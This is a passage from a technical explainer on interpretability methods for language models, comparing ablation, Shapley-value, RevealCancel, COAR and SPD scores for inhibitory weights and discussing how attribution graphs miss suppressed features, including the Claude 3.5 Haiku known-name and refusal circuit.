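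The second sample contained 7,765 weights chosen at random. Judged by their average effects, 47.6% were helpful, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful, though many of these averages are too close to zero to be sure of the sign. The combined effect of the harmful weights was only about 8% as large as that of the helpful ones.

The helpful effects are also very unevenly distributed. Based on the sample, 2.43% of the model's weights (about 8 million) would account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% (about 45 million) would account for 99%. These percentages come from adding up the effects of separate ablations, so they don't predict what the model's loss would be if all the other weights were removed together.

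Both samples include positive and negative weights, so the overall figures don't show whether inhibitory weights are helpful more or less often than excitatory ones.

### The missing comparison

None of these results shows how much the counterfactual recomputation itself contributes. Unlike weight size, effectiveness takes into account how often the source is active, how much the target matters for the output, and what happens at the threshold. The pruning results reflect all three together.

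The comparison with expected attribution doesn't isolate the effect of the recomputation, because Turner and colleagues used $\Delta f$ in both scores for weights that target features. The similarity they found among about 27,000 weights shows only that following an effect all the way to the output probabilities makes little difference.

The evidence from the newline feature is also inconclusive. The feature fires weakly on some whitespace tokens, so a linearized score would have given the negative weights some credit for reducing its activation there. They might have ranked high even without the recomputation.

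A direct test would score each of the 105 million weights into features twice, once with $\Delta f$ and once with the linearized formula, and check which ranking agrees better with helpfulness. The result for negative weights would be the most informative. Turner and colleagues' program can already collect several versions of a score in one pass over the data.

The recomputation may make little difference to the model as a whole. Weights into features are generally less effective than weights into logits, so even large corrections to their scores might barely change the pruning results. The recomputation is more likely to improve explanations of individual features.

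### Better scores or better units

Turner and colleagues don't expect much from further improvements to the score, because tens of percent of the weights are helpful and pruning by effectiveness already reaches a similar density before the loss gets worse. They think it more promising to look for a better basis, meaning a different set of units for describing the model. For example, if tokens were grouped by language or part of speech, a single weight would replace thousands of weights between individual tokens. Several of their transcoder features respond to more than one concept, and they suspect the attention heads do too.

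The right units are in dispute. According to thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most neurons in large language models already have one main function.

The argument against better scores depends on judging weights one at a time. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out that this ignores interactions between weights removed together, so they learn all the scores jointly. At each training step, their method picks at random how many weights to keep, turns down the lowest-scoring weights, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss.

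They tested this on a close copy of the toy network Olah and colleagues had used to compare easily computed scores. The learned scores identified the true connections far better than weight size, ERA or TWERA did. Keeping only the weights with the highest learned scores gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, because it removed harmful interference.

This suggests that a better ranking can sometimes help a great deal, but the toy network is a favorable case. Only about 1% of its possible connections are real, so it certainly has a sparse description. The language model may have no such description in terms of tokens and features. The test also includes no inhibitory connections, like the earlier comparison on the toy network.

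A score that handles thresholds correctly could also help explain individual features, even if it allowed no further pruning of the model. A reader needs only a handful of weights to understand the newline feature, and several of the most important are negative.

The amount of computation required is a more immediate obstacle in frontier models. Turner and colleagues think effectiveness and helpfulness may be useful for studying effects on logits in other settings, but for the other families they recommend developing substitutes that need less computation, such as ERA and TWERA. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that TWERA depends on the dataset used to measure which features fire together. Effectiveness also depends on its dataset, because it is an average over the training text.

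Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a use of TWERA in larger models. Researchers assembled ten groups of three to five features that activate on similar text and promote similar tokens. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when the researchers intervened on it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group, and scored each ranking from 0, if the correct feature came first, to 1, if it came last. Random rankings would average 0.5.

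With only examples of activating text, the average was 0.457. Adding the later features that each candidate connects to most strongly by TWERA improved it to 0.381, and also adding the promoted tokens improved it to 0.355. The improvement is modest, and Anthropic presents the small test as preliminary. TWERA is zero for a weight that always silences its target, so the lists could include later features that a candidate excites or dampens, but not those it always silences.

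## When several weights suppress the same feature

Counterfactual ablation removes one weight at a time, so it fails when two inhibitory weights are each strong enough to silence a feature alone. Take a feature with a threshold of 1 and no bias. It receives 2 from an excitatory weight and −3 from each of two inhibitory weights:

| Inhibitory weights removed | Pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
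| none | −4 | 0 |
| either one | −1 | 0 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

Both inhibitory weights score zero because removing either one alone leaves the feature off. Removing both makes it fire at 2. On this token, the scores would not distinguish the two weights from interference weights, although together they are the only reason the feature is off.

With excitatory weights, ablation can count the same output more than once. If a feature with the same threshold receives 0.8 from each of two excitatory weights, removing either one silences it. Ablation therefore credits each weight with the full output of 1.6, and the scores add up to twice the activation. Linearized attribution does better here because it assigns 0.8 to each weight.

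### Removing weights in groups

The formula extends easily to a group $S$ of weights:

$$\Delta f(S) = f - \text{JumpReLU}\Big(f_{\text{pre}} - \sum_{i \in S} s_i w_i\Big)$$

This gives −2 for the two suppressors together and 1.6 for the two excitatory weights. It is difficult to know which groups to test, because a feature with 20 active inputs has 190 pairs of inputs and more than a million possible groups.

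Because a single feature's pre-activation is a sum, there is a shortcut for finding the smallest group of inhibitory contributions whose removal makes the feature fire. Removing all of them at once gives the highest output the feature could reach. If it still doesn't fire, inhibition isn't what keeps it silent. If it does, one can restore the contributions and remove them one by one, starting with the largest, until the feature crosses its threshold. The shortcut doesn't work for suppressors in different layers if removing one changes how active another is.

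In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that removing several weights together has nonlinear effects. In their pruning experiment, deleting all the low-scoring weights, almost half of the total, barely raised the loss. If many of those weights had scored low only because others suppressed the same features, deleting them together would have switched on features that should be silent. Any such hidden suppression therefore can't have mattered much to the model's predictions.

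This is weaker evidence about redundancy in general. The deletion also removed excitatory weights, and their absence may have kept some features inactive. Two weights that duplicate each other in some contexts can also score well on average if each acts alone in others, so such pairs would have survived the pruning.

### Sharing the effect with Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are inputs to the feature. The calculation adds them one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the output when it arrives:

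$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ players and $f(S)$ is the feature's output when only the players in $S$ are present.

With the excitatory input fixed at 2, the two suppressors are the players. Whichever is added first lowers the output from 2 to 0, and adding the other then changes nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each is assigned its average effect of −1. These shares add up to −2, the effect of the pair. The two excitatory weights of 0.8 are assigned 0.8 each, which removes the double counting.

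Removing one suppressor changes nothing and removing both changes the output by 2, so a share of −1 does not predict the result of any removal. The share also depends on the choice of players. If the excitatory input is a player too, a suppressor changes the output only when it is added after the excitatory input and before the other suppressor. That happens in one of the six orders, so each suppressor gets −1/3 and the excitatory input gets 2/3. These shares sum to zero, the feature's actual output.

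Redundancy also makes each weight's share smaller. If ten weights could each silence the feature alone, and the excitation stays fixed, each gets −0.2. A researcher who keeps only weights with scores beyond ±0.5 would discard all ten, but would keep a single suppressor with the same effect as the ten combined.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of players, which means about a million evaluations for 20 players and about a trillion for 40. Averaging over a random sample of orderings of the players takes fewer evaluations but gives only an estimate.

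### RevealCancel and its two groups

In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues introduced an approximation that takes much less compute, the RevealCancel rule for DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT is one of the finite-difference methods that Sundararajan and colleagues criticized. It explains how a unit's output differs from its output in a reference state, which here can be the state with no inputs. DeepLIFT's simpler Rescale rule divides this difference among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. The feature with two suppressors has an output of zero both with and without its inputs, so there is no difference to divide and all three inputs score zero.

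RevealCancel first adds up the positive contributions, $z^+$, and the negative ones, $z^-$, separately. As *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains, it then measures the effect of each sum before and after adding the other, and averages the two results. For a feature with activation function $g$, no bias and a reference input of zero, this means

$$y^+ = \tfrac12\big[g(z^+) - g(0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[g(z^+ + z^-) - g(z^-)\big]$$

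$$y^- = \tfrac12\big[g(z^-) - g(0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[g(z^+ + z^-) - g(z^+)\big]$$

With $z^+ = 2$ and $z^- = -6$, the positive side gets 1 and the negative side gets −1. RevealCancel divides each side's total among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so each suppressor gets −0.5. If the excitation were only 0.5, too little to fire the feature even without inhibition, every score would be zero. So the rule can distinguish suppression from interference on a given token.

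*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows where these numbers come from. The positive inputs alone would raise the output by 2, and the negative inputs alone would not change it. Together they leave the output at zero, so their interaction is −2, and RevealCancel assigns half of that to each group.

The two totals are exact Shapley values for two players, the positive side and the negative side. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) treats Rescale as the version with one group and RevealCancel as the version with two. More groups would bring the scores closer to the full Shapley values, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of groups. Two groups require only four evaluations of the activation function. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) notes that this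 is still more computation than Rescale needs.

RevealCancel's coarse grouping makes strong inhibition easier to see when suppressors are redundant. With ten suppressors and the excitatory input as separate players, the inhibitory side's full Shapley values would total only −0.18. RevealCancel would still assign that side a total of −1, though each weight's score would be only −0.1.

### Fitting a linear model to random ablations

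Shapley values and RevealCancel are practical for one feature, where each evaluation is a single threshold function. For a whole model, each evaluation is a full run. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, therefore estimate scores from a random sample of joint ablations. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), sets the weights of a random few percent of a model's components to zero, records the output on one example, and repeats this many thousands of times. It then fits a linear model:

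$$\text{output} \approx b + \sum_i w_i\, m_i$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if component $i$ is present and 0 if it has been ablated. The fitted coefficient $w_i$ is the component's score.

The test is whether the scores predict the results of new random ablations. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, Shah and colleagues ablated 5% of the 22,720 convolutional filters in each of 100,000 runs. COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual outputs. Adding up the effects of removing each filter alone, the best of the four competing methods, reached only 0.34. Part of the gap may be because COAR learned from ablations of the same size as those in the test. However, its accuracy fell only slowly when the size changed. On a smaller classifier, the correlation was 0.74 for the 10% ablations used in fitting and 0.68 for ablations of 15%.

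COAR also worked on two language models:

| Model | Components | Ablations per example | Average correlation when ablating 5% / 2.5% / 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, on short stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 200,000 | 0.83 / 0.85 / 0.89 |
| Phi-2, on yes-no questions | 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors | 100,000 | 0.58 / 0.66 / 0.66 |

These correlations don't show that COAR handles redundant suppressors. Suppose each of two suppressors has an independent 5% chance of removal, the excitation stays fixed, and the output is 2 if both suppressors are removed and 0 otherwise. Removing one suppressor raises the average output from 0 to only 0.1, because the other is also missing in just 5% of runs. Its score is therefore −0.1, compared with −2 for a weight that silences the feature alone. With both suppressors gone, the linear model would predict an output of about 0.2 instead of 2.

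Double counting also remains. Each excitatory weight of 0.8 gets a score of 1.52, and the constant $b$ absorbs most of the excess. Ablating more components at once shrinks both errors. At 50%, the scores would be −1 and 0.8, the same as the Shapley values with other inputs fixed. But a language model with half its components missing would hardly resemble the original.

A linear model can miss such pairs and still have a high overall correlation, because removing a random 2.5% of GPT-2's components removes both members of a given pair in only about one run in 1,600. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model can't fully describe how components interact, and suggest trying decision trees or kernel methods.

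They also tried halving the activations of the chosen components instead of setting them to zero, which disturbs the model less. Halving would hide the pair completely, because even with both suppressors at half strength, the feature's pre-activation is 2 − 3 = −1, so the feature stays inactive in every run.

The closest Shah and colleagues come to testing COAR on inhibition specifically is an editing experiment that ablates the components that most reduce the margin of the correct answer over its strongest rival. They trained an image classifier on data in which a small blue square often marked airplanes, so adding the square to other images cut the classifier's accuracy to 37%. Ablating 25 components raised it to 84%. These components may suppress the correct answer or simply promote "airplane", and the margin doesn't distinguish between the two.

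### Learning which parts a model can do without

COAR takes a model's components as given. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, use random ablations to learn the components as well. Their method, SPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, or subcomponents, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. For every input, a small network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance $g$, a number from 0 to 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random factor:

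$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad r \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with an importance of 0 may be set to any strength. Training penalizes any difference between the altered model's output and the original's, and a separate penalty pushes the importances toward zero. A subcomponent should therefore end up with zero importance only if the model can do without it, whichever other unimportant subcomponents are also weakened or removed.

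If the two suppressors were subcomponents with zero importance, the feature's pre-activation would be $2 - 3m_1 - 3m_2$. It would exceed the threshold whenever $m_1 + m_2$ fell below one third, which happens in one run out of 18. Training would correct these errors by raising the importances until they added up to at least one third, since a single suppressor at one-third strength is enough to keep the feature silent. SPD would thus detect that the feature needs suppressing, but the penalty on importance would determine how importance is divided between the two weights.

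The same rule detects a single suppressor that other tests can miss. Suppose a feature receives 2 from one subcomponent and −3 from another. Deleting both leaves the feature inactive, so a method that removes all seemingly unnecessary parts at once could discard the suppressor. SPD also samples runs that keep the excitation but weaken the suppressor, and the feature activates in those runs.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether SPD recovers the known parts of toy models. In one model, which represents 40 features in 10 dimensions, the learned subcomponents pointed in the correct directions (cosine similarity 1.000) and had nearly the correct lengths. In another, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, SPD found one subcomponent of the input matrix for each function. Results for the deeper toy models varied with the random starting point. None of these experiments isolates suppression.

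Random sampling becomes less reliable as redundancy grows. With three suppressors of −3 instead of two, only one run in 162 would make the feature fire. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to SPD that also uses an optimizer to search for the most damaging ablations. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, this method found about 10,000 subcomponents that the model uses at least occasionally. An average of 205 of them matter at any one token position.

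When Bushnaq and colleagues weakened the unimportant subcomponents at random, the model's loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.84. When an optimizer chose which ones to weaken, the KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 optimization steps and 25.3 after 160. Subcomponents that look dispensable in random tests can therefore be essential in combination. The researchers do not think complete robustness to such attacks is necessarily desirable. The damage could come from many kinds of interaction besides lost suppression.

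The optimizer may also miss some suppressed features. It follows gradients, and the model's activation function, GELU, is almost flat for strongly negative inputs. When several weights strongly suppress a feature, slightly weakening one of them would change the output very little, so the gradient for weakening it further would be small.

### What each score means

The methods give different numbers for the same two features because they measure different things:

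| Method | Each suppressor | Each excitatory weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one weight | 0 | 1.6 | effect of that removal alone |
| Removing both weights | −2 for the pair | 1.6 for the pair | effect of losing the group |
| Shapley values, other inputs fixed | −1 | 0.8 | fair share of the group's effect |
| RevealCancel | −0.5 | 0.8 | proportional share of the positive or negative side's effect |
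| COAR, 5% ablated | −0.1 | 1.52 | average effect across many damaged models |
| SPD | at least 1/3 for the pair | 1 | strength the weight must keep, from 0 to 1 |

Someone who plans to change a single weight needs to know the effect of removing that weight alone, and zero is the correct answer for either suppressor. Shapley values are suited to dividing responsibility among weights, and COAR to predicting the effect of random ablations. The most direct test of why a feature is inactive is to remove all its inhibitory inputs together. A score of zero for each weight rules out inhibition only if the feature also stays inactive in that test.

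## Silent features in attribution graphs

Removing all of a feature's inhibitory inputs at once shows whether suppression is keeping it silent, but researchers must first choose which feature to test. The largest transcoder for Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and on average only 235 of them are active on a given token. Most of the rest are silent because the text has nothing to do with them, but some are silent because other features suppress them. The attribution graphs that Ameisen and colleagues use to trace a model's computation on a single prompt leave out all silent features by default.

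### Building a graph for one prompt

To build an attribution graph for a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make a copy of the model that replaces the MLPs with transcoder features. They hold attention patterns and normalization factors fixed at their values on that prompt, as linearized attribution requires, and add constant corrections for the transcoder's errors. The copy then matches the original model's activations and outputs exactly on that prompt.

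The graph has four types of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the transcoder's errors, and the logits of likely next tokens. A feature that is active at several positions has a node at each. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear route between the two, both directly through the residual stream and through attention heads. Unlike a virtual weight, it depends on the prompt, because the routes through attention depend on where the heads attend.

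This formula applies even when the target is silent, so the edges into a silent feature add up to its pre-activation, just as they do for an active one. The zero derivative that hides silencing weights doesn't affect these edges, because it applies to the feature's output and the edges describe its input. Silent features are missing from attribution graphs only because the graphs don't include nodes for them.

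The formula gives zero for every edge leading out of a silent feature, because the feature's activation is 0. If a researcher adds a silent feature to the graph, the incoming edges show what is suppressing it, but no path leads from it to the output. The graph therefore can't show what the feature would have done if it had been active.

One reason to leave silent features out is the computation they would add. Each target node requires one backward pass through the model, which computes the edges from all earlier nodes. A 20-token prompt with 235 active features per token needs about 4,700 passes. Giving every silent feature a node at every position would require about 600 million passes.

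An attribution graph can show inhibition of an answer because logits have nodes even if the model suppresses them. When an 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", its graph contains basketball features with positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit. If the basketball features completely silenced another feature, that feature would not appear in the graph.

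### Influence scores without signs

Even with only active features, a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph using a score for each node's influence on the output. They first make every edge weight positive, either by taking its absolute value or by setting negative weights to zero. They then divide the weights into each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these shares, the total influence along paths of every length is

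$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

A node's score is its influence on the logits, weighted by the probability of each logit's token. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, and then the edges that carry about 98% of what remains.

Suppose three sources, A, B and C, contribute 4, 1 and −3 to a feature with a threshold of 0.5. Its pre-activation is 2, so it is active.

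| Source | Edge | Share, using absolute values | Share, with negatives set to zero | Target's output if the source's contribution is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | falls by 2 |
| B | 1 | 0.125 | 0.20 | falls by 1 |
| C | −3 | 0.375 | 0 | rises by 3 |

Taking absolute values gives C the second-highest share, but the share doesn't show that C inhibits the target. Setting negative weights to zero gives C no influence, even though removing its contribution would change the target more than removing either of the others.

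Longer paths make both problems worse. If a source raises a logit by one route and lowers it equally by another, its net effect is zero, but taking absolute values adds the two routes together. If a source dampens an active inhibitor, it indirectly raises the inhibitor's target. Setting negative weights to zero deletes both edges of that path, so the source gets no credit for this effect.

The pruning code that Ameisen and colleagues published ranks by absolute value, so a strong inhibitor of an active feature can survive, and its edge is still negative in the finished graph. If an inhibitor silences its target completely, however, the target has no node, so the graph cannot show the edge between them. Such an inhibitor can stay in the graph only because of its effects on other features.

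Their tests of the influence score don't cover these cases. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph and measured how much the later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the predicted influence. But they compared absolute changes, so the result doesn't show how often the graph predicts the right direction. They also divided each change by the later feature's original activation, which is impossible for a feature that was silent before the ablation.

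Another measure, completeness, estimates how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features instead of unexplained errors. The graph for "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", scores 0.80. Silent features don't count toward this measure either, so a graph could score a perfect 1 and still omit the suppressed feature that explains the answer.

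### Known names and the "can't answer" features

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a case in which a suppressed feature does explain the answer. The paper examines why Claude 3.5 Haiku admits ignorance about some people and makes up answers about others.

Researchers invented a person called Michael Batkin. When the model had to continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it produced "pickleball". Its original training would encourage this, since such a sentence usually ends with a sport. When a user asked in a dialogue which sport Batkin plays, the model apologized and said it could find no record of him. When asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

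The graph for the apology contains two competing pathways. Sports features promote the names of sports, but "can't answer" features promote the apology more strongly. The "can't answer" features typically fire when the assistant questions the premise of a request or explains that it lacks information. Their input comes partly from features that are active in almost any dialogue between a user and the assistant, so the "can't answer" features seem to be on by default. "Unknown name" features add to this input and also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

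Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model answers when features for familiar people and answerable questions suppress the refusal. They couldn't have tested this with an ordinary graph for the Jordan prompt, because it would have left out any silent "can't answer" features. Instead, they took the "can't answer" features they had found on the Batkin prompt and traced the inputs to them on the Jordan prompt. These features were all silent or less active than on the Batkin prompt. "Known answer" and "known entity" features, activated by features related to Michael Jordan, were inhibiting them.

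They then changed the activations of these groups of features and observed the model's answers. In two further prompts, they asked the model to name a paper by Josh Batson and one by the better-known Andrej Karpathy. The model declined for Batson, but for Karpathy it named a famous paper he did not write.

| Question about | Original answer | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | apology | activate known-answer and known-entity features | names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
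| Michael Jordan | "Basketball" | inhibit known-answer features | sometimes answers with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan | "Basketball" | activate unknown-name features | no refusal |
| Josh Batson | apology | activate known-answer features | makes up an answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | wrong paper | strongly inhibit known-answer and known-entity features | eventually refuses |

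The Karpathy example suggests how some false answers arise. Several known-answer and known-entity features were weakly active, presumably because the name was familiar. They inhibited the "can't answer" features even though the model didn't know a correct answer. With those features inhibited, the model produced a plausible guess.

These experiments support the proposed circuit, but the changes in the model's answers are stronger evidence than the drop in the "can't answer" features. During an intervention, Lindsey and colleagues hold the MLP outputs in a range of layers at values calculated in advance. Within that range, direct effects on other features have to match the graph, whatever the original model would have done, so the method itself may produce part of the drop. The researchers also regard effects on outputs as the most important test.

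The interventions failed to produce a refusal about Michael Jordan, which suggests that the circuit is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues also had to make the interventions quite strong compared with the features' normal activations, and they take this as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. They chose the case because the method worked on it. They estimate that attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

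### Two prompts compared with one removed contribution

Comparing two prompts measures something different from counterfactual ablation. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives an input of 3 from general dialogue features on both prompts. On the Batkin prompt, unknown-name features add 1. On the Jordan prompt, known-entity features contribute −3.5 and silence the unknown-name features.

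| Prompt | Dialogue features | Unknown-name features | Known-entity features | Pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Jordan | 3 | 0 | −3.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Jordan, without the known-entity contribution | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Removing the direct contribution on the Jordan prompt gives a $\Delta f$ of −3. The outputs on the two prompts differ by 4, because the comparison also includes the suppression of the unknown-name features. With real prompts, the comparison would also include every other effect of changing the name.

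The recomputation needs only the feature's threshold and the edges into it, and the graph method can already provide both for any feature a researcher selects. It could therefore show how much each inhibitor matters on the Jordan prompt without an invented athlete, although the researchers used one, Batkin, to find the feature to examine.

### An attempted replication in Gemma 2 2B

An informal experiment looked for a similar circuit in Gemma 2 2B, using transcoders trained separately on each layer. This version of Gemma was not trained as an assistant and showed no default refusal, so the experiment couldn't test whether known names suppress such a refusal.

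The model gave "basketball" a probability of 72.8% after "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and 3.4% after the same prompt with "Michael Batkin". The experimenter identified 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin. Turning them on at their normal strength in the Batkin prompt raised the probability of "basketball" to 8.7%. At twice that strength, the probability reached 12.5% and "basketball" became the top prediction. At five times, the probability fell to 1.6%.

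This is weak evidence for a circuit like the one in Claude. Features specific to the Jordan prompt probably include some that represent basketball, and activating those would promote "basketball" without lifting any inhibition. In Claude, activating the known-answer and known-entity features produced a seemingly random sport, as expected if those features removed an obstacle to answering without supplying an answer.

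Ablation didn't reveal a distinct circuit either. Removing all 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but removing the same number of random features lowered it by about 29. The experimenter also found 106 features that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but not for three invented names. Removing them had less effect than removing 535 random features, though that comparison is hard to interpret because the two sets differ in size.

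The graph for Batkin contained 9.7 million negative edges, compared with 6.8 million for Jordan. The Batkin prompt also activated more features, 7,035 compared with 5,804, which could explain the difference without any greater inhibition for unknown names. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of features, which would predict about 47% more edges, and the actual increase was 43%. Both counts also exclude edges into silent features, where the suppression of a refusal would appear.

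### Finding suppressed features

Ameisen and colleagues describe two ways to find silent features worth adding to a graph. One is to compare pairs of prompts, as in the Jordan and Batkin study, and examine the features that are active on at least one of them. They expect such comparisons to be important in many future analyses. But this method requires a hypothesis. In that study, someone had to suspect that familiarity with a name mattered before making up the name Michael Batkin. Like activation patching, the comparison also misses suppression common to both prompts.

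Comparing a pair of prompts also produces many irrelevant candidates. Of the roughly 426,000 features in Gemma's transcoders, 4,697 were silent for the Batkin prompt but not the Jordan prompt. Most were probably silent because nothing in the Batkin prompt excited them. Removing all the negative edges into a candidate at once would show whether inhibition is keeping it silent.

The other idea requires no hypothesis about the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating active features and looking for silent ones that are only "one ablation away" from being active. They mention this as a possibility and report no test of it. If only direct effects count, a silent feature $t$ with pre-activation $h_t$ and threshold $\theta_t$ qualifies when some active source $s$ satisfies

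$$h_t - A_{s \to t} > \theta_t$$

A silent feature has a nonzero $\Delta f$ when removing one source's whole contribution activates it. The most negative edge into the feature determines whether any source can do this.

The search would take less computation if it started from the active features. For the 20-token prompt, calculating the edges into every silent feature would take about 600 million backward passes. Ablating each active feature in turn and checking which silent ones begin to fire would take about 4,700 forward runs, although each run would have to recompute millions of features. This method would also detect indirect suppression, in which the ablated feature acts through other features.

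Strong inhibition pushes a feature far below its threshold. Examining only the silent features closest to their thresholds could therefore discard the most heavily suppressed features first, although this selection is easy to make because an ordinary forward pass already gives the pre-activations.

Even the known-name circuit might fail the one-ablation test. Lindsey and colleagues intervened on groups of similar features, inhibiting them by setting their activations to negative multiples of the original values. If the known-entity features are redundant suppressors, the search would have to remove whole groups of them, which raises the problem of choosing the groups again.

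The search could also return too many candidates. A feature that fires after an ablation may have almost no effect on the output, so a useful search would have to estimate how much each newly active feature changes the prediction. The graph's influence score can't provide this estimate, because it is zero for every feature that is silent on the original run.

### Graphs built by ablating features

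A graph can avoid some of these problems if its edges come from actual ablations. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) built such graphs for Geneformer, a transformer that processes gene activity data from individual cells, with tokens that stand for genes. Sparse autoencoders supplied 4,608 features in each of its 18 layers.

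Kendiukhov chose 120 source features, 30 from each of four layers, all with clear biological labels. He ablated them one at a time on data from 200 cells and measured every feature in the later layers, including silent ones, so he could detect any that began to fire. He drew an edge if the average change was large compared with its variation (a Cohen's $d$ above 0.5 in absolute value) and sufficiently consistent across cells. The resulting graph has 52,116 edges, and he calls 80.1% of them inhibitory.

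This label means the opposite of what it usually does. Kendiukhov calls an edge inhibitory if ablating the source lowers the target. But a target that falls when its source disappears was receiving support from it, which is normally called excitation. The same convention applies to his graph for scGPT, another single-cell model:

| Effect of ablating the source | Kendiukhov's label | Usual meaning | Geneformer | scGPT |
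|---|---|---|---|---|
| target falls | inhibitory | source supports target | 80.1% | 65.5% |
| target rises | excitatory | source suppresses target | 19.9% | 34.5% |

Kendiukhov's interpretation agrees with the usual meaning. He explains the first group as features that depend on the source, and the second as features that ablation releases from suppression. One of his "inhibitory" edges runs from a DNA repair feature to a DNA damage response feature, which he says the repair feature "causally drives". The "inhibitory dominance" in the paper's subtitle therefore means that excitation dominates. Suppression accounts for about a fifth of the edges in this Geneformer graph and about a third in scGPT.

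Even with the labels corrected, these counts do not give the number of inhibitory weights, because each edge combines all the routes from source to target. For example, if one feature suppresses a second and the second suppresses a third, ablating the first raises the second and lowers the third. The graph then shows the first feature as supporting the third, although both connections between them are inhibitory.

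The number of edges is also uncertain. Kendiukhov's totals for the four source layers add up to 164,872, more than three times the figure for the whole graph. It isn't clear which set of edges the percentages describe.

In a follow-up paper, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated all 4,065 features in layer 5 that were active often enough to test. Using 20 cells and measuring three later layers, he found 1,393,850 edges in 17.7 hours of computation. He describes this as a 27-fold increase over the earlier graph, but he attributes that graph's 52,116 edges to 30 source features, when they came from 120. The two experiments also used different numbers of cells and later layers, so the ratio is not very informative.

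The result is more useful as evidence that it is practical, in a model of this size, to ablate thousands of active features one by one and record every change. A search for features that would start firing after a single ablation would need the same procedure. Each run would take far more computation in a frontier language model.

In the exhaustive map, 8 of the 20 features with the most outgoing edges had no biological label, so the earlier method of choosing sources would have excluded them. A researcher who looks for suppressed features only among those with a clear meaning could likewise miss those without one.

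Kendiukhov also removed features in groups of three. On average, removing two features together produced 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and removing three produced 59%. He interprets this as redundancy and concludes that the model has no logical gates that require several features at once.

The ablation results don't support that conclusion. If a target needs two sources, removing either one silences it, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects, as he observed. Backup suppressors make the joint effect larger than the sum, which happened in only 7 of the 5,000 target measurements. That suggests little backup suppression in the groups he tested, but he tested only eight, and seven consisted of features from a single biological pathway.

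## Attention heads and neurons that suppress an answer

An experimenter can remove one virtual weight's contribution without replacing it. An attention head is harder to remove because its output is almost never zero and later layers may depend on its usual value. The experimenter has to choose a replacement for that output, and the choice can change how strongly the head seems to suppress an answer, or whether it seems to suppress it at all.

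### Two kinds of suppression in one circuit

Much of the evidence comes from a single task in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. They measured performance by the logit difference, the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of them.

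Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Four "S-Inhibition" heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence. Three "Name Mover" heads then attend to a name and copy it to the output. They found these connections using path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on another sentence, but only along chosen routes.

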